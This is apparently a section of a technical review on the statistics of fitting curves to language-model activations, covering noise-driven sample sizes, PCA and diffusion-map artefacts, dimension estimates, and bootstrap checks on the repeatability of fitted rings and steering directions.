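| Unlabelled, bounded perpendicular noise | n^(−2/(2+d)) | 2.8 times | 2,048 times |
| Unlabelled, Gaussian noise | 1/log n at best | Sample size squared | Sample size squared |
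| Density ridge in 64 dimensions | n^(−2/72) | 69 billion times | 69 billion times |

### What doubling the noise costs

The rates describe how the error shrinks as n grows and the noise stays fixed. For interpretability, it is often more useful to know how the required n depends on the noise, because the noise differs greatly between concepts and between kinds of prompt. With labels, this follows from V/n. Doubling the noise quadruples V, so the same accuracy takes four times the data.

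Lo and Khoo (2024), in *Method of Moments for Estimation of Noisy Curves*, analyse the unlabelled case for a curve made of straight pieces. The curve is open and lies within a ball of radius 1, and the samples are spread evenly along it. The noise is Gaussian, with a known standard deviation σ of at least 1 in every direction. This is so large relative to the curve that neighbouring samples can come from distant parts of it, so methods that trace a path through the samples fail.

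Only the cloud's moments remain. The first moment is the average position, the second is the set of averages of products of two coordinates, and the third is the same for products of three. If σ is known, one can correct each moment for the noise to estimate the curve's own moment. Sampling error remains, and at high noise the variance of the kth estimated moment grows as σ^(2k)/n. Detecting a difference between two curves therefore takes about σ² samples if the difference appears in the first moment, σ⁴ if it first appears in the second, and σ⁶ if it first appears in the third.

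Lo and Khoo prove that the first two moments are not enough to identify a curve with four segments in four dimensions. Such a curve has five vertices and so 20 unknown coordinates, but the first moment supplies only 4 equations and the second only 10. For almost every such curve, there is another at any small mean squared distance Δ with the same first two moments. If the sample is smaller than a constant times σ⁶/Δ, any method for choosing between the two curves will be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

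For almost all curves with four or more segments, no other nearby curve has the same third moment, so a number of samples proportional to σ⁶ is also sufficient if the search starts close enough to the true curve. Doubling the noise therefore requires 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples, compared with four times as many for a labelled fit.

Rings can need even more samples. If a square's sides are 1.73 times a circle's radius, the two shapes have the same first and second moments, and their symmetry makes every third moment zero. By the same argument, the number of samples needed to tell them apart then grows as σ⁸ at high noise, so doubling the noise requires 256 times as much data.

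This result is consistent with the 1/log n limit for Gaussian noise because Lo and Khoo fix the number of segments in advance, which rules out the ever finer ripples that the limit depends on. With σ fixed, their error shrinks as n^(−1/2), the same rate as for a labelled average.

The theorem doesn't cover the weekday ring, whose noise in the plane is too low, at most 0.46 radii along each axis. Weaker concepts come closer to the theorem's range. When Modell predicted release years from activations, the R² for the leading functions was between 0.34 and 0.44, so the noise had 1.3 to 1.9 times the variance of the signal even in the directions chosen to show the signal best. Modell had labels, but a researcher without them would need a number of samples that grows faster with noise.

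### Why a rate is not a sample size

A rate leaves out the constant in front of it, and two methods with the same rate can differ a hundredfold in the data they need. *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference* is unusually explicit about what goes into the constant. For noise-free samples, it bounds the expected Hausdorff distance by

(c / (τ (αf)^(2/d))) · (log n/n)^(2/d),

where τ is the smallest reach allowed, f is the lowest sampling density anywhere on the manifold, α is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, and c is an unspecified number.

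The density f matters most for language models. If ordinary prompts produce activations on one stretch of a curve a tenth as often as the theorem assumes, the fit needs roughly ten times as many samples. If they never produce activations there, as may be the case on the stretches between weekdays, f is zero and there is no guarantee. The reach and the density are also unknown in practice, and the settings of earlier optimal methods depended on both.

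The method in *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference* needs no labels. It fills in the space between any samples that fit inside a ball of radius t, which for a curve means joining close neighbours with straight segments. It increases t until the distance between the filled-in shape and the samples stops growing in proportion to t. The method's error shrinks at the optimal rate as samples are added, so in the worst case straight segments are as good as any smooth curve, up to a constant factor. A spline does better only if the true curve is smoother than a lower bound on its reach guarantees.

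Worst-case lower bounds can also overstate the problem's difficulty, because they depend on bumps and ripples just too small for the sample to reveal, and a model may have no such features. The ripples that Karkada and colleagues derive from text statistics get weaker as they get finer. If a researcher assumes an exact circle in a known plane, only the centre and radius have to be estimated, and the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) even without labels. But if that assumption is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error.

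A simulation can give the required sample size, which the theory leaves out. The researcher draws n samples from an invented ring, adds noise with the covariance measured in real activations, and increases n until the fitted ring is close enough to the invented one. The result holds only for rings like the invented one, but it includes the constants, and the noise need not be Gaussian or perpendicular to the curve.

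## What high ambient dimension does to distances, dimension estimates and PCA plots

Most of the rates for unlabelled fits depend on the intrinsic dimension d, which is 1 for the weekday ring. The ambient dimension D also matters, because a method without labels can use only the positions of the samples, and each of the D coordinates adds its own noise to the distance between any two of them.

### Neighbours and strangers

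Take two activations x = z + e and x′ = z′ + e′, where z and z′ lie on the manifold and e and e′ are independent noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate. Their squared distance is

‖x − x′‖² = ‖z − z′‖² + 2(z − z′)·(e − e′) + ‖e − e′‖².

The middle term averages to zero. Each coordinate of e − e′ has variance 2s², so the last term averages 2Ds². For a ring of radius 1 and s = 0.1, this term averages about 82 in 4,096 dimensions, while the squared distance between opposite points on the ring is only 4.

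The table applies this to seven weekdays evenly spaced around a ring. The first three result columns give typical distances in ring radii. The last column gives the chance that a given sample is closer to a sample from the next day than to another sample from its own day.

| Ambient dimension | Same day | Next day | Three days away | Next day nearer than same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.96 | under 0.1% |
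| 64 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 2.25 | 2% |
| 4,096 | 9.05 | 9.09 | 9.26 | 37% |

In the full layer, a sample from the far side of the ring is only 2% further away than one from the same day. Choosing the nearer of two samples is therefore not much better than guessing which one is from the same day.

The confusion arises because the noise term varies from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of √(8D)·s². Here that is 1.8, more than twice the squared distance between neighbouring days (0.75). The noise term's average of 82 does not cause the confusion by itself, because it is the same for every pair.

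### What survives in a graph

Diffusion maps can cancel the constant part. If noise adds c to every squared distance, the Gaussian weight between two samples becomes

exp(−(‖z − z′‖² + c)/ε) = exp(−c/ε) · exp(−‖z − z′‖²/ε).

The factor exp(−c/ε) multiplies every weight in a row except the sample's weight with itself, which stays at 1 because that distance is zero. After each row is divided by its total, the relative probabilities of moving to the other samples are unchanged, but the probability of staying is higher. In the earlier seven-day example with ε = 1, the random walker stayed where it was with probability 0.46. With s = 0.1, this rises to about 0.76 in 64 dimensions, and in 4,096 dimensions the walker almost never moves.

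El Karoui and Wu (2014), in *Connection graph Laplacian methods can be made robust to noise*, therefore recommend setting the self-weights to zero and linking every pair of samples instead of only nearest neighbours, since noise changes which samples count as nearest. They prove that the graph's eigenvalues and eigenvectors then stay close to the noise-free ones as long as √D·s² is small compared with the squared size of the signal, up to a logarithmic factor. This allows the noise vector to be much longer than the signal. At s = 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the noise vector is 6.4 times as long as the ring's radius, and √D·s² is 0.64, which is near the limit of what the method can handle.

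Shortest-path methods such as Isomap have no such remedy. Every link is at least about √c long, or 9 radii in the example, so the length of a route depends mostly on how many links it has. A direct link between opposite points on the ring is 9.3 radii long, whereas a route with one stop halfway is 18.3. If every pair were linked, the direct link would always be the shortest route. Averaging before building the graph helps, and Xu and colleagues did this with 40 answers for each persona. If the noise in the answers is independent, this divides c by 40.

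Ding and Wu (2020), in *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and bandwidth on graph Laplacian spectrum*, analyzed the case where the self-weights are kept. They measure signal strength by λ, the signal's variance along one direction divided by the noise variance of one coordinate. On this scale, the total noise is D. They assume that the number of samples is comparable to D and use the weights exp(−υ‖x − x′‖²/h), where υ is a constant and h is the squared bandwidth.

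| Signal λ | Bandwidth h = D | Bandwidth h = D + λ |
|---|---|---|
| Well below D | Nearly the eigenvalues of pure noise | The same |
| Between D and D² | Close to the noise-free graph, after rescaling and a constant shift | Close to the noise-free graph |
| Far above D² | Signal and noise mix; beyond about D³ each sample links only to itself | Close to the noise-free graph |

The failure in the bottom row occurs even though the data there are almost clean. A bandwidth that matches such low noise is far smaller than the distances between samples, so no sample has any neighbours.

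Below D, a few eigenvalues still stand out from the rest, but their count does not give the number of signal dimensions. The curvature of the Gaussian weight function creates some of them, and even a signal along one straight line can produce several.

Since λ is usually unknown, Ding and Wu suggest setting h to a quantile of the squared distances between samples, which has the same effect. They choose the quantile that makes the most eigenvalues stand out. On 400 samples from a twisted closed curve, this gave eigenvectors closer to the noise-free ones than setting h to the median distance or to D. The signal in that test had roughly 2,000 times the total variance of the noise, so the result supports their choice of bandwidth but doesn't show that diffusion maps work on weak signals.

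PCA tolerates far more noise of this kind. With about as many samples as coordinates, PCA can detect a direction once λ exceeds roughly 1. For a ring of radius 1, λ is 1/(2s²) along each axis, so each threshold corresponds to a noise level. The table ignores constant factors.

| Method | λ must exceed about | Largest s, D = 64 | Largest s, D = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion map with self-weights | D | 0.09 | 0.01 |
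| Diffusion map without self-weights | √D | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| PCA | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This is the best reason to run PCA before an unlabelled fit. If PCA finds the plane of the ring, the problem moves from the bottom row of the first table to the top row.

All these calculations assume that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is not true of activations. In the prompts that paired a clock time with a day, the two ring directions held 25% of the variance, so the remaining variance adds about six squared radii to a typical squared distance. If that variance is spread equally over P directions, the standard deviation of the added amount is √(2/P) times its average, or 0.13 squared radii for 4,096 directions and 2.7 for ten. El Karoui and Wu allow some directions to be noisier than others, but only if the variance in each direction is small compared with the signal. The hour of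 the day varied more than either ring direction, so these activations don't meet that condition.

### How many dimensions there are

When the directions are not equally strong, the natural replacement for P is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is now the variance along the ith principal component. It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and weak directions barely change it. Researchers often use it to describe how many dimensions a representation occupies, but it depends heavily on the number of samples.

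Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating dimensionality of neural representations from finite samples*, show that for n samples of D coordinates the usual estimate follows

1/PR(estimated) ≈ 1/n + 1/D + 1/PR(true),

provided that all three numbers are large and the samples have similar lengths. If the true value is 100 and D is 4,096, the estimate is about 33 from 49 prompts and 81 from 483. A researcher could therefore compare two concepts of equal dimension and find a large difference, simply because one had more prompts.

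The bias comes from pairing samples with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio is effectively an average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over all pairs of centred samples. A sample paired with itself contributes the fourth power of its length, which is much larger than the typical value for two different samples. These self-pairs are 1/n of all pairs, so they matter most when n is small. Chun and colleagues leave them out and make the same change to every other term, including those that centre the data. This requires at least four samples. The corrected estimate is still slightly biased because it is a ratio of two estimates, but on artificial data with 50 true dimensions it came close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

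They also tested it on Llama 3, using the final activation from each of 483 sentences in nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the usual estimate fell and the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low in every layer, though it still showed the dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Comparing layers on the same prompts is therefore safer than comparing concepts with different numbers of prompts.

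Another version removes noise by recording every input twice and multiplying only values from different recordings, so that no error is multiplied by itself. Repeating a prompt would not help in a language model, because the activation would be identical. One could instead put the same concept value in two unrelated contexts and treat the context as noise.

The participation ratio measures the dimension of the flat space that a manifold occupies. It is 2 for a flat circle, whose intrinsic dimension is 1. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use small neighbourhoods instead, where noise can obscure the manifold's shape. TwoNN, a popular estimator that uses only the distances to the two nearest neighbours, greatly overestimated the dimension in a noisy simulation by Chun and colleagues. In contrast, a participation ratio computed within a neighbourhood is too low when the neighbourhood contains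 few samples. The 15 to 23 dimensions that Xu and colleagues reported for 2,000 personas could therefore be too high or too low.

In theory, intrinsic dimension should be easy to find. *Minimax rates for estimating the dimension of a manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) bounds the probability that the best possible method picks the wrong integer dimension. The paper's method measures the shortest path through all n samples. As n grows, the length of this path levels off on a curve but keeps growing roughly as √n on a surface. Without noise, the probability of error falls faster than exponentially, as n^(−n/(D−1)), where D is the ambient dimension.

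The constants make this bound useless for activations. If the reach τ is less than 1, the bound also contains the factor τ^(−(D²−D)n). With a reach of 0.5 in 64 dimensions, the bound exceeds 1 until n passes about 2^250,000, so it guarantees nothing at any sample size we could collect. Kim and colleagues explain that a manifold with a small reach can look higher-dimensional than it is. They also note that an earlier analysis with noise in every direction found a slower, exponential rate.

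### Sinusoids from smooth data

PCA plots can mislead even without noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a path with no designed shape, in which each step goes in a new random direction. The aim was to interpret the smooth curves seen in plots of a network's weights during training.

With far more dimensions than steps, the random directions are almost perpendicular to one another. The inner product of two positions on the path then depends only on how many steps they share. The resulting table is nearly the same in every row apart from a shift, so its eigenvectors are sinusoids, like those of the table of months. After n steps, the kth principal component at step t is proportional to

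cos(πkt/n),

and it holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 91% for the first six together. Plotting the second component against the first gives the same parabola as a diffusion map of an open curve, and other pairs give the looping figures known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

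The participation ratio of this walk is 2.5, even though it moved in 1,000 independent directions. So a low participation ratio does not show that a path is confined to a few dimensions.

Other smooth data behave the same way. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a 2023 study by Shinn in which PCA produced oscillating components from signals that did not oscillate but were smooth or were shifted copies of one another. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same link between principal components and Fourier waves for physical systems that look the same at every site of a grid.

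A random walk that has to end where it began appears as a ring in a PCA plot, because its components come in pairs of a sine and a cosine. For a closed walk over seven days, the first pair shows the days in calendar order around the ring and accounts for 66% of the variance. One should therefore expect such a plot whenever each day's activation resembles those of its neighbours, counting Sunday and Monday as neighbours.

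### Are the circles artefacts?

Karkada and colleagues use the same algebra to derive the circle of months from a table of how often months occur near each other. They also cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), who observed cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and found that nonlinear autoencoders learn circles from them by approximately performing PCA. These results could be taken to mean that the circles are as uninformative as those of the random walk.

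PCA only rotates the axes and discards some of them. It can hide distances between activations, but it can't make the activations for December and January similar. The circle is a real property of the model, though its cause is unremarkable. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the word vectors contain the sinusoids before anyone plots them.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence containing two months, the ring of months persisted in word embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency varies with the season, which can give the months their order even when no two months share a sentence.

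The plot is much weaker evidence for a smooth, nearly flat curve. The pairwise distances between a set of points determine its shape. In this theory, if co-occurrence decays exponentially and slowly with distance, the distances between months are the same as in a closed random walk of twelve steps. Such a path turns by about 95° at every month, compared with only 30° on a flat ring. Fitting a cubic spline assumes that the path changes direction gradually, and nothing in the theory implies that it does.

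Dividing the year more finely would make this worse. The amplitude of the nth ripple falls only as 1/n, so as the number of values grows, the curve's length grows without limit and its reach goes to zero. The convergence theorems for manifold fitting then no longer apply. A real model has finitely many dimensions, so it must cut off the finest ripples, which makes its curve smoother, but the statistics of text don't determine where the cutoff falls.

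The ripples carry information. Using word embeddings of years, Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe located the year more precisely as they gave it more of the sinusoidal components. But when the number of components reached the number of training words, the probe fitted those words perfectly and its error on other words peaked.

### A curve packed into six dimensions

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies character count, a case where a curve has a known use. The paper examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model uses this count to work out when the next word will no longer fit on the line.

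Gurnee and colleagues found that the average activations for the 150 counts trace a twisting curve, and that six principal components capture 95% of their variance. They also trained a separate probe to recognise each count, and six components capture 82% of the variance of those probes' weights. A linear probe predicts the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not rule out a curve.

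Six components hold 91% of the variance of a random walk, so neither percentage is evidence of a special curve. The similarities between the vectors are more informative. Vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions, vectors for more distant counts point in somewhat opposite directions, and vectors for even more distant counts are similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing.

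They explain it with an idealised circle of vectors in which each is similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. That arrangement needs about as many dimensions as there are vectors. Suppose only five are available. The best approximation keeps a constant and the first two pairs of sinusoids. If the original similarity falls off very sharply, the new similarity between vectors an angle Δ apart is

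(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5.

The function is 1 at Δ = 0, falls to zero at 72° and −0.25 at 104°, then climbs back to 0.20 at 180°. It must ripple because a few low-frequency waves cannot add up to one narrow peak. The same ripples appeared without PCA in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours along the curve and repelled the rest.

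A random walk in its full space has no such ringing: the covariance between two positions falls steadily with the distance between them and does not become positive again. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the average activations, probe weights and sparse dictionary directions, so the model itself seems to have packed the curve into a small space.

Interventions support this. Removing the leading components of the averages substantially increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. The comparison with random subspaces of the same size is weak evidence, because a random subspace of a large layer contains little of any signal, but the restriction to line breaks is hard to explain otherwise. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count in only the six dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line.

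The model also appears to use the shape. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with a similar curve for the line width. This would be impossible if the count lay along a single direction. The rotation raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching vectors from about 0.25 to close to 1. Each head adds a small offset, so it responds most strongly a certain number of characters before the end of the line.

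### PCA before fitting, and a test for the plot

For labelled fits, it matters whether PCA runs on individual activations or on averages. Wurgaft and colleagues run it on individual activations, and keeping 64 components removes neither noise nor signal from the 49 weekday prompts. Gurnee and colleagues run it on the averages for each count, which ranks directions by how much they vary with the concept. If every weekday appears with the same mix of hours, averaging by weekday mostly cancels the effect of the hour, so the hour direction no longer ranks first.

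Keeping too few components is also a problem, because it removes part of the ring's shape. On a ring whose ripple amplitudes fall off as 1/n, the first two components hold only 61% of the variance. A curve fitted in that plane looks cleaner than the ring in the model, and steering along it would leave out the other components.

Shuffling the labels is the usual check on such plots, and it can rule out a pattern built from sampling noise. But it can't distinguish a random walk from a packed curve, because neighbouring values are similar in both. A stricter null model is a simulated random walk, closed if the concept is cyclic, with the same number of values and the same step lengths as the averages, plus the measured noise. The researcher can then compare the real path with the simulated one on how sharply it turns and how similar its distant values are.

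| What lies behind the plot | Same order in new prompts | Turn from one step to the next | Similarity of distant values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | No | About 120° | No pattern |
| Similar neighbours and nothing more | Yes | 90° or slightly more | Falls steadily |
| A smooth curve in few dimensions | Yes | Well below 90° if the values are close together | May fall and then rise again |

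For seven weekdays, the turn would be 51° on a flat ring and about 100° on a closed random walk, so the two should be easy to tell apart. Noise in the averages makes the turns look sharper, because an error in Tuesday's average lengthens the step from Monday and shortens the step to Wednesday, or the reverse. The researcher can correct this by splitting the prompts in half and taking one step from the first half and the next step from the other, so that no error is multiplied by itself. Chun and colleagues do much the same with their two recordings.

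## Whether the same path comes back when the fit is repeated

Splitting the prompts in half also allows the simplest test of repeatability, which is to fit a curve to each half and measure how far apart the two curves lie. For averages, the typical gap is twice the error of the full fit, because each half has half as many prompts and both halves contribute error. A single split gives only one number, which could be small by luck. The bootstrap gives a distribution by refitting the curve to many samples drawn with replacement from the data.

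### A confidence band for a density ridge

Chen and colleagues turn such refits into a confidence set for a density ridge. First, estimate the ridge R̂ from all n samples with bandwidth h. Then draw a bootstrap sample and estimate its ridge R̂* with the same bandwidth. For every point on R̂, find the distance to the nearest point on R̂*, and keep the largest of these distances:

T = max over x in R̂ of min over y in R̂* of ‖x − y‖.

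The analyst repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the 90th percentile of the results, t. The 90% confidence set contains every point within t of R̂. In the plane, this is a band of constant width around the curve.

The method works because a refit differs from R̂ by about as much as R̂ differs from its own target. T measures distance in only one direction, so a stretch missing from a refit widens the band but a spurious extra branch does not. A test of repeatability should therefore measure distance in both directions. Chen and colleagues also average the squared distance from each point of R̂ to the refits, to show which stretches are least certain.

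The confidence band is built to cover the smoothed ridge, which is the ridge that unlimited data would give at the same bandwidth. Chen and colleagues drew 500 points around a circle and set the bandwidth h by Silverman's rule, a standard formula based on the spread and number of the samples. For a ring of radius 1 with noise of 0.16 along each axis, this rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.26, and the smoothed ridge has a radius of about 0.95. The band covers that smaller ring with the stated confidence but may miss the true ring entirely.

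With h fixed, the guarantee's bound on coverage error shrinks only as n^(−1/8), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes 256 times as many samples. The proof also assumes that the ridge consists of closed curves without ends or crossings, which suits cyclic concepts such as weekdays but not ages.

Qiao (2020), in *Asymptotic Confidence Regions for Density Ridges*, constructs regions for the ridge of the unsmoothed density as well. The region contains every point x where the estimated density curves downwards across the ridge and

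√(n h^(D+4)) · ‖Q(x) V̂(x)ᵀ ∇p̂(x)‖ ≤ a.

Here V̂(x)ᵀ∇p̂(x) is the estimated slope across the ridge, Q(x) scales it by its sampling error at x, and a comes from extreme value theory. The region is a tube of varying width, and the method also works for surfaces.

One can choose a bandwidth small enough to make the smoothing bias negligible next to the random error, or estimate the bias with a second bandwidth and subtract it. Qiao notes that the first option cannot be used with Chen and colleagues' method, because their proof requires a bandwidth at which the bias is larger than the random error.

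Qiao also allows points where the density's slope is zero, which earlier proofs excluded. This matters for weekdays because, if the activations form seven clusters around a ring, the density along the ring has seven peaks and seven low points, so its slope is zero in 14 places.

Even so, neither kind of region corrects for the noise itself, which pulls the ridge inside the curve that generated the data.

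### Resampling templates for a spline

A spline through labelled centroids avoids this bias, and the labels allow a stricter comparison. Let s(u) be the original spline and s*(u) a refit. Instead of looking for the nearest point, compare the two at the same position:

T = max over u of ‖s*(u) − s(u)‖.

A refit in which Tuesday has slid towards Wednesday now counts as different, even if it traces the same ring.

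Prompts from one template are not independent, so drawing them one at a time makes the resamples more alike than new data would be. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts in language models, gives this reason for drawing whole groups of related items, which is called a cluster bootstrap. For a spline, each draw should take a template with all its prompts for all seven days. This also preserves the shift that the template gives to every day.

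If each template supplies seven prompts per day and accounts for half the noise variance, drawing single prompts instead of whole templates would make the band half as wide as it should be. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) reports that, in data on conversations between language models, a cluster bootstrap gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as independent draws did.

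The number of templates limits how well resampling them works. With three templates there are only ten different resamples, and the intervals are on average about 18% too narrow. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language-model training, resamples templates and then items within each. Because it has only three or four templates, it also reports an interval from a bootstrap that resamples only the items. Wurgaft and colleagues use one template for their weekday questions, so every resample would be identical and the band would have zero width, however uncertain the curve is.

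*SameFact* (2026), a study of how models respond to safety facts, has 43 families of templates. It resamples whole families, then repeats the analysis with each family left out in turn. For a fitted curve, the second step would show whether a bend comes from one unusual template.

Even the 20 templates that Gupta and colleagues used may be too few to show that the weekday path is curved. With 20 templates, the typical error in each centroid is about 0.05 radii, by the earlier estimate. If the errors are Gaussian and lie in the plane of the ring, the largest of the seven stays below 0.11 radii in 95% of samples. A band of that width contains both the arcs between the days and the straight chords, because the arcs rise only 0.099 radii above the chords. Making the band narrower than the arc's height would take about 27 templates, or more if errors outside the plane also count.

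### What refits of activations have found

No published study appears to have put such a band around a spline in a language model's activations. Xu and colleagues ran the nearest test for a curved path, on the graph distances behind their persona routes. They repeated the following 100 times: draw 10% of the points, recompute the distances, and compare their order with the original order using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of distances ranked the same way minus the share ranked the opposite way.

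| Test surface | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Sphere | 0.85 |
| Rolled-up sheet, little noise | 0.82 |
| Rolled-up sheet, three times the noise | 0.76 |
| Rolled-up sheet, little noise, in 10 dimensions | 0.74 |

A τ of 0.82 means that 91% of pairs of distances are ranked in the same order, and a τ of 0.74 means that 87% are. But all four tests used synthetic two-dimensional surfaces with 5,000 points. The persona data has only 2,000 points and about 20 intrinsic dimensions, and Xu and colleagues expect the distances to be less accurate for it.

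Two routes can have nearly the same length but pass through different personas, so the order of distances is also weak evidence about the route. A direct test would remove a tenth of the personas, keep the two endpoints, recompute the route, and measure how far it lies from the old one. Removing points suits neighbour graphs better than drawing with replacement, because drawing with replacement duplicates some points, and a duplicated point's nearest neighbour is its own copy.

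Tiblias and colleagues report narrow error bars from cross-validation for almost all their datasets. These show how well a circle or line fits held-out prompts, but not whether the fitted shape stays in the same place. In fivefold cross-validation, any two fits also share three quarters of their training data.

There is more evidence on straight directions, mostly cosines between an original fit and a refit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) refits directions for moral concepts, such as care versus harm, on 200 bootstrap samples. The average cosine with the full-data direction was 0.74–0.80 in the first six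 layers and above 0.80, the paper's threshold for stability, in the later ones.

These cosines look better than they should, because the refit and the reference share data. Suppose a direction is a difference of averages, with noise whose squared length is r times that of the signal. In many dimensions, two separate samples give a cosine of about

1/(1 + r),

whereas a bootstrap refit and the original give about

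√((1 + r)/(1 + 2r)).

As r grows, the expected cosine between two separate samples falls to zero, but the bootstrap cosine falls only to 0.71. A bootstrap cosine of 0.74 is therefore close to what pure noise would produce. The table converts the reported figures to the cosine expected between two separate samples, assuming that all these directions behave like averages.

| Study | Comparison | Reported cosine | Expected between separate samples |
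|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | 100 pairs with the 500 that include them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | Bootstrap refit with original, early layers | 0.74–0.80 | 0.17–0.44 |

Fitted probes may behave somewhat differently from averages, but the early layers need more data. Chen and colleagues use distances between refits, which have no such floor.

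*CircuitSteer* (2026) comes closer to comparing separate samples. It draws examples twice from the same pool for Gemma 2 2B, and the resulting steering vectors have cosines of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. The sets of internal connections behind the vectors agree less, overlapping by 77% for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy. Averaging over many components hides these differences, so getting a similar vector twice does not show that the same connections produced it.

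For a curve, a cosine of 0.90 between repeated fits may be too low to show that a direction is stable. It corresponds to an angle of 26°, and on a ring of seven days the arc leaves each day at 26° to the straight line to the next day. A direction could therefore count as stable even if its error were as large as the angle between the curved path and the straight one.

The most repeatable directions come from a chemistry model that compresses molecules, written as strings of symbols, into 256 numbers. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to these numbers for each chemical property, then refitted it on 100 bootstrap samples. The median cosine similarity between the refitted and original directions was close to 1 for nearly every property, as expected with about 635,000 training molecules.

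Elabid and colleagues warn that bootstrap stability is not evidence that a direction is free of confounds. In their data, the number of heavy atoms in a molecule has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of its string, so a probe for atom count may largely find the direction for length, and do so in every resample. They therefore subtracted the part of each property that could be predicted from length and three other string statistics. The probe's R² was 0.98 for the full atom count and 0.66 for the remainder, yet the directions were about equally repeatable before and after the correction. A weekday curve can be confounded in the same way. If Monday prompts mention mornings more often than Friday prompts do, the same difference will appear in nearly every resample.

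### Choices that every resample shares

A bootstrap also repeats the analyst's decisions in every refit, so the band shows how the result varies with the sample but not how it would vary if someone else had designed the fit.

Results depend on the layer. Using graph distance on Llama, Xu and colleagues picked the more similar persona in 63.1% of test items in layers 4–8, 68.2% in layers 12–16 and 65.8% in layers 20–24. They chose the layer that scored best on 200 held-out personas. For weekdays, the layer determines whether steering produces steps or a smooth slope, but the separate effect of token position is still unclear.

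Changing the family of prompts can greatly change even a straight direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computes vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, one for each of several kinds of cue in the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the vectors have cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, and a fourth is unaligned with them. In a comparison across datasets, one vector aligned with none of the others, but it came from layer 3, so the difference may be due to the layer rather than the dataset. A curve has more ways to change than a direction, and nobody seems to have measured the distance between weekday curves fitted to two families of prompts at the same layer and token.

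The number of principal components had little effect on Xu and colleagues' results. Keeping 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the variance gave scores of 67.1%, 68.2% and 68.0%. Setting the number of neighbours in the graph to three, five or ten times the intrinsic dimension gave 66.9%, 68.2% and 67.4%. These scores are averages over 10,000 test items, so individual routes may have changed more.

The position of a density ridge depends on the bandwidth h. In the earlier example of a noisy ring, raising h from 0.26 to 0.4 radii shrinks the ridge's radius from 0.95 to 0.89, and the ring disappears when h exceeds about 0.69. Bootstrapping at h = 0.26 and at h = 0.4 would therefore put bands around two different circles.

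The order of the knots is easier to check. Repeating Gupta and colleagues' shortest-tour test in each resample would show how stable the order is. The test is more likely to fail for 91 ages than for seven well-separated days.

### Rotating the coordinates

The coordinate system is also a choice, but a less obvious one because researchers inherit it from the trained model. Rotating all the activations in a layer and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a measurement that changes under such a rotation cannot be a property of what the model computes.

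*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tested parallel analysis, a common way of choosing the number of principal components. The method shuffles the values of each coordinate independently across samples, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data usually give.

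The shuffled data depend on the choice of axes, so rotating a dataset can change the result of the test. Suppose all the variation lies along one direction. If that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves its variance unchanged, so the component fails the test. If the data are rotated so that the direction is spread over three coordinates, shuffling removes the correlations between those coordinates, and the component passes given enough samples.

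Karasan applied five rotations to each of five small language models and checked that their outputs stayed the same. The measurement used parallel analysis to decide whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Across 75 comparisons, the number of components changed for a median of 79% of texts and the decision for 26%. In a control that changed only the random seed of the shuffling, none of 1,200 decisions changed. The component counts usually moved by only about 2 out of 39, but the measurement was a weak classifier to begin with, so small shifts could flip many decisions. A researcher who only reran the analysis with new seeds would have seen no decisions change and missed the effect of rotation.

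Karasan also tested a score that keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance. Rotation changed this score by less than one part in ten million, and it distinguished the two kinds of text about as well.

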